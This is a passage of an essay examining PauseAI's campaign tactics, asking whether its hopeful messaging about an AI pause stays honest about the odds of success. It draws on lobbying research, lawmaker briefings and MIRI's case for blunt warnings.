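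Form letters can still help. *Writing Your Representatives* says most of the New Hampshire emails were probably form letters, and they seem to have worked. A template probably does better with a state legislator who gets three emails about a bill than with a member of Congress who gets hundreds. For Congress, PauseAI's advice to add a personal reason for writing seems more important than the template. The handwritten letters at its teach-ins take even more effort, which is part of their value.

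### What campaigners report from meetings

PauseAI UK says 63 British politicians signed its open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. DeepMind had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK points to the timing, but DeepMind may have had other reasons. PauseAI UK also says it proposed and helped organize a parliamentary debate on AI safety that December, and that several signatories spoke.

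A later PauseAI UK campaign shows how one supporter experienced a well-prepared request. The group wanted the government to introduce a law making AI companies liable for harm their models cause, and it asked supporters to write to their MPs and request a meeting. One supporter in Oxford, who had never contacted an MP and found the idea daunting, described the process as "shockingly smooth". PauseAI UK supplied a draft letter, a policy briefing and directions to the right entrance. Three constituents went to the meeting together, expecting ten minutes, and got forty-five. The MP signed the campaign's open letter afterwards.

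ControlAI, another group that campaigns on extinction risk, sends its own staff to brief politicians. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes briefings to more than 70 British lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025. When García Martínez and colleagues made a clear ask, one in three lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had warned ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording. García Martínez recommends showing lawmakers the list of scientists and company heads who have warned about extinction. Citing company heads did not work well with the conservatives in Engagious' research, so the effect may depend on the audience.

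These are campaigners' own accounts, with no comparison group. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, and campaigners have reasons to publicize their successes. Signing a statement is also easier than voting for a law. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect from the lobbying, which is a reason to be wary of impressive stories about meetings. But the lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, and didn't necessarily bring voters from the district.

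I still think the British results are decent evidence for a narrower claim, that plain talk of extinction doesn't stop politicians from agreeing to a modest request.

### Whether small actions lead to larger ones

Even if one email does little, it could be worth asking for if the sender goes on to do more. The classic evidence that small requests can lead people to accept larger ones is *Compliance Without Pressure*, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. They asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. About 17% of those approached for the first time agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Later experiments on this "foot-in-the-door" effect have generally found much smaller differences.

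A small action can also make people feel they've done their part. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza found that people who showed token support for a cause in private were more likely to give substantial help later than people who showed it in public. The researchers think public support satisfies the wish to look good, while private support reminds people of their values. This suggests a letter would be a better first request for PauseAI to make than a social media post, although nobody in these experiments was asked to help stop an AI race.

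PauseAI UK relies on small steps leading to bigger ones. It finds that people sign up for a conference more readily than for a protest, so it holds the two close together and invites conference-goers to both. After its first conference, in London in June 2025, one volunteer started and funded the next one, in Brussels, and several people who attended that one have since met their members of the European Parliament. The conference may well have prompted these meetings, but people willing to travel to another country for a weekend of training in AI activism would probably have done something anyway.

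## Does hopeful messaging cost candor?

A volunteer who believes that AI will probably kill everyone, and that governments probably won't stop it, may feel uneasy telling strangers that the situation isn't hopeless. This objection rests on three premises: advocates should say what they believe about the danger and the odds of averting it; some of them believe that catastrophe is likely and a pause unlikely; and a rule to inspire hope pushes those people to sound more optimistic than they are. If all three are true, following the rule means misleading their audience.

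PauseAI accepts the first premise. In its list of values, it says it is free to speak its mind because it has no stake in an AI company, and that "We do not sugarcoat our message to make it more palatable." But a campaign has its own incentives, since it needs recruits and donations, and hopeful people probably supply more of both. The second premise is true of at least some volunteers. One longtime campaigner with PauseAI US thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, but still campaigns.

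The objection therefore depends on the third premise, and whether that holds depends on what the hope is about. Hope needn't soften the claim that the danger is real. A doctor can tell a patient that her illness is often fatal and that there is a treatment. PauseAI's leaders don't soften it. Fournes has written in an online discussion that he would be happy to see more people "freaking out about AI". But an encouraging speaker can easily promise more than she believes when making the other two claims, that people can avert the danger and that the listener's own action would help.

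### A speaker who gives a pause one chance in ten

Suppose Dana, the school bus driver in the invented pitch to parents, privately thinks there is a 10% chance that governments will agree to a pause in time.

An advocate who expects to lose can honestly say "It's not too late" and "A treaty like this is possible" if she believes both, but "We're going to win" would misrepresent what she expects.

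"A pause is entirely achievable" is harder to judge, but it is misleading coming from Dana. The words are literally true, since Dana thinks governments could agree to a pause if they chose to. But people don't normally call something entirely achievable when they expect it to fail nine times out of ten.

A speaker can honestly offer a stronger hope if she attaches a condition to it. Suppose she thinks a mass movement for a pause has a one-in-eight chance of appearing, and that a pause has a 60% chance with such a movement and a 3% chance without one. Her overall estimate for a pause is then 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.875 × 0.03, or about 10%. She can therefore say, "If millions of people demand this, we'll probably get it." She should add that getting millions of people is the hard part, or her listeners will think a pause is likely.

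A hopeful message can truthfully tell people that their letter could help, but not that it will make the difference, because one letter is very unlikely to change the outcome of a vote in Congress.

If a parent asked Dana, "Do you think this will work?", she would have to answer, "Probably not. I'd say one in ten." If that answer shocked the audience, her pitch had misled them. She quotes Hinton's odds of extinction but gives no odds for the treaty, and the omission helps her pitch. She could fix that by saying, "It's a long shot, and I think it's worth a Thursday evening." She might lose some attendees by saying so. The experiments on AI warnings didn't test a message like this.

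A volunteer who puts the chance of success at one in a thousand has a bigger problem, because "the case is not lost" would be only technically true. She could leave that part of the talk to a colleague, or talk about smaller gains she does expect. Da Rui and Fournes argue, for example, that an organized constituency helps any serious safety policy, not only a pause. PauseAI US tells donors that most of its impact will probably come from making more moderate measures possible, and people at a library talk deserve to hear that too.

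### PauseAI's own wording

The rule is compatible with Dana's 10%, but some of PauseAI's other statements are not. After the attacks on Altman's home, PauseAI called a pause "entirely achievable". In a statement about its London march in February, PauseAI (2026) said that a pause is "more likely than you might think", citing the support in principle of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Whether that is true depends on how likely the reader already thought a pause was, and a chief executive gives up very little by supporting one in principle.

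In *Into the endgame*, PauseAI calls a pause "the only solution guaranteed to work". An AI system can't kill anyone if nobody builds it, but a real treaty could fail because a government might cheat or researchers might find a way to build dangerous systems with much less computing power.

These statements are in some tension with what Fournes wrote in about September 2026, which was that he and his colleagues thought things might go well for humanity "for the first time in a very long time". PauseAI could reply that calling an outcome achievable doesn't mean calling it likely. That is true, but few readers would guess from "entirely achievable" that the speaker had been so pessimistic for so long.

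PauseAI doesn't seem to have published its own odds. The ten core positions that PauseAI expects every spokesperson to state confidently include a forecast that AGI is likely within a decade, and another that the problem of aligning it with human values very likely won't be solved in that time. None of them says how likely a pause is. Da Rui and Fournes do put a number on part of the plan: Fournes is more than 80% confident that, with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. But they also list five conditions for a pause:

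- a visible public mandate
- enough agreement among elites
- political will in several major powers
- a technical framework that is ready to use
- the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action

If each of the five conditions had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of getting all five would be about 8%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. The conditions aren't independent, since a public mandate makes political will more likely, so the true chance should be higher. Even so, someone can be fairly optimistic about every step and still expect the whole plan to fail.

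PauseAI's advice on hedging adds to the problem. Its *Take action* page advises people to leave out caveats so that they don't sound less concerned than they are. That reason applies to hedges about the danger, but not to hedges about the chance of success, which may be the most important thing the listener hears. PauseAI ends the page by comparing the situation to the *Titanic*. It admits that time may be short, says that people can still try, and then adds, "We can do this!" Dana could say the first two without hesitation, but probably not the last.

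PauseAI's best defense of hopeful messaging is that pessimism is self-fulfilling. This is a good reason to argue with anyone who calls a pause impossible. But if a campaigner's optimism raised the chance of a pause from 10% to 12%, it would still be false to say "We'll probably win."

### How achievable a pause looked in late 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 made a pause look less far-fetched. In September, Fournes wanted the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, to announce a summit on a pause treaty. On November 30, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in "We need to draw a line in the sand" (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. This is real progress towards international agreement, but governments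 could sign an agreement on all of these measures and still let companies build more powerful systems.

The United States matters more, and the signs there are mixed. IBTimes UK's *Three AI Titans, One Terrifying Warning* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk all warned in September that AI was moving too fast, and that President Trump rejected a slowdown. Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) reports that after talks with Xi Jinping in November, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

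Public support hadn't made politicians bold either. Wilkins (2026) found in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* that neither party was willing to exploit voters' mistrust of AI companies before the midterm elections. But the industry's money was less overwhelming than it first looked. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a political fund that launched with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, reported no new donations in its latest quarter. By October, funds that favor AI safety had become a major force.

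The biggest problem with the claim "entirely achievable" is time. Da Rui and Fournes hope to reach critical mass in two to three years. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" (November 2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. At that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Attendance at PauseAI UK's protests is growing more slowly, doubling about every seven months according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The London march in February drew about 300 people. If attendance kept doubling every seven months, it would take nearly five years to reach 100,000.

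PauseAI's own forecast makes this worse. *Into the endgame* predicts that people will probably lose control of the next generation of systems, in which case a movement that matures in two years will probably be too late. Da Rui and Fournes are counting on a triggering event that could bring a sudden surge of support, which they think a movement must already exist to use. That could happen, and the jump in interest that September suggests that public attention can move quickly. But nobody controls whether such an event occurs, so the plan is closer to Dana's long shot than to "entirely achievable".

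### Whether bluntness works better

Some advocates think they don't have to choose between candor and effectiveness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gives three reasons for stating the danger without softening it: many other organizations already soften the message, as do people who privately agree with MIRI; audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them; and a demand this drastic makes sense only to people who have heard the full reason for it. MIRI accepts that some people will dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term, in exchange for a reputation for straight talk.

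Nate Soares of MIRI made the case at greater length in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner at which advocates told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting in as little as three years. Soares also points to the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private.

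His other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already so mild that it undermined the warning, since people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He admits the veto fits both explanations.

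The endorsements are encouraging, but there was no gentler version of the book for comparison. His argument about SB 1047 is also a problem for PauseAI, whose volunteers warn people of extinction and then hand out stamps for letters. ControlAI's success with British lawmakers suggests that the problem is manageable, but Dana probably does need to explain how a letter could help lead to a treaty.

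One commenter under *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* worries that talking about extinction at protests makes people look like caricatures of doomsayers, because AI safety lacks the scientific consensus that climate activists can cite. MIRI answers, in Soares's essay, that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern, so advocates shouldn't talk as if it were a fringe view. That is a fair answer to the charge of being a crank, but it doesn't establish a scientific consensus.

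The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* is gentler, advising people to start from shared values, point to real incidents, listen first and admit uncertainty. It also warns that a speaker who offers no source of hope will predictably leave people hopeless, a stronger claim than the experiments on fear support. For hope, it suggests mentioning that governments are testing AI models and that about thirty countries are coordinating through safety institutes. In Roniger's experiment, hope of this kind seemed to reduce support for a pause. Such examples also go out of date, as when the American AI Safety Institute, one of those mentioned, dropped "safety" from its name in 2025.

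These positions are closer than they sound. The Center for AI Safety tells people to be honest about what they don't know, and Soares ends his essay with hope and a request to pre-order the book. He says that if it does well, maybe humanity will choose differently "and maybe we won't all die", and the repeated "maybe" lets him offer hope without promising anything.

### Leading with nearer harms

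Speakers can also fail to be candid by leaving things out. Someone who worries mainly about extinction but talks only about jobs says nothing false, but the audience doesn't learn her main reason for speaking.

A PauseAI organizer spent about a year weighing this approach and decided against it. At first the organizer thought that people who joined over nearer harms would later come to care about extinction, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. That didn't happen. A Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organizer now wants every campaign to center on extinction and use current events as occasions to talk about it. When PauseAI protested DeepMind's broken safety commitments, the protesters used signs and speeches to explain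 that extinction was a major reason to care.

PauseAI still campaigns on nearer harms. Da Rui and Fournes describe a 2026 campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses worries about work to start a conversation about catastrophe. In France it led to an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, three simultaneous demonstrations and partnerships with six organizations. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that people rank messages about jobs first and those about extinction last. The organizer's failure with one Facebook group isn't strong evidence against it.

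The slogan is also honest, as long as the volunteer goes on to explain the rest, because "not just" tells people there is more to come. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting under da Rui and Fournes' post, estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI. The Australian group tries to bring its conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction, so that the movement doesn't become a general campaign against AI.

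### Acting without expecting to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued that people can do without hope of success. In an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", posted on April Fools' Day 2022, he wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI. He proposed that people judge their efforts by how much they improve the odds of survival, with each doubling of the odds counting as one unit of dignity. Moving the odds from 1:1000 to 1:500 then counts as much as moving them from 1:2 to 1:1.

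This gives a pessimist a reason to keep working, and Yudkowsky explicitly rejects pretending that a doomed plan will succeed. But the scale is an odd guide to choosing between projects, since the first change adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds about 17. People who already devote their lives to a cause may find dignity in a likely defeat, but it would be hard to persuade strangers this way, such as parents at a school meeting, who have other demands on their time.

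The longtime volunteer who expects everyone to die soon takes a similar approach and tells newcomers that action relieves anxiety. This volunteer grew more anxious over about a year of helping PauseAI online, broke down one evening, and then started a local group in Arizona. Handing out flyers was terrifying at first, but almost everyone was nice. After one meeting, a state representative drafted and later introduced an AI transparency bill. The volunteer still feels anxious when acting and depressed when not, but the anxiety is now about things like preparing presentations. A commenter under *AI risk timelines* also reports that doing something about the threat helps.

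People who burned out are less likely to be around giving advice, so these accounts may make activism sound better for mental health than it is. Telling volunteers that there are no adults in the room could also make things worse for a conscientious person, who may see every evening off as a failure to save the world. The Arizona volunteer replies that anyone in crisis should put getting well first, because others will carry on the work in the meantime. Being honest about the odds also helps, because volunteers who know that one letter is unlikely to decide a vote in Congress have less reason to feel guilty about resting instead of writing it.

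When PauseAI was running short of money in 2026, a commenter brought up the effect on morale. Fournes replied that PauseAI was being open about its finances but was careful not to make people "more worried than the situation warrants". It would also be a good rule not to make people more hopeful than the situation warrants.

### Despair and violence

In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. Goldman reports that the suspect was 20 and that the attack raised questions for groups campaigning against AI. A co-founder of one such group, Stop AI, had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. PauseAI presented its hopeful message as a democratic alternative for people desperate enough to turn to violence.

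That is plausible, but a handful of attacks can't establish it, and critics could equally blame the warnings of extinction. The argument also gives PauseAI a reason to offer hope whether or not it is justified. A desperate person who later learned that PauseAI had exaggerated might conclude that peaceful methods had failed.

PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence also limits candor about people. It cited attacks on character when it withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US, so a member who thinks an AI executive is wicked shouldn't say so on PauseAI's behalf. Some critics replied that if building these systems endangers everyone, it's reasonable to judge the people who build them. PauseAI can answer that its members are still free to describe what those people did, and that an organization can't easily know anyone's motives.

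The case against violence holds even if a pause is unlikely. PauseAI calls violence morally wrong before discussing tactics, and da Rui and Fournes warn that violent factions could destroy the movement's legitimacy. If a desperate listener came up to Dana after her talk, she could truthfully tell him that a pause is unlikely and that a firebomb would make it even less likely.
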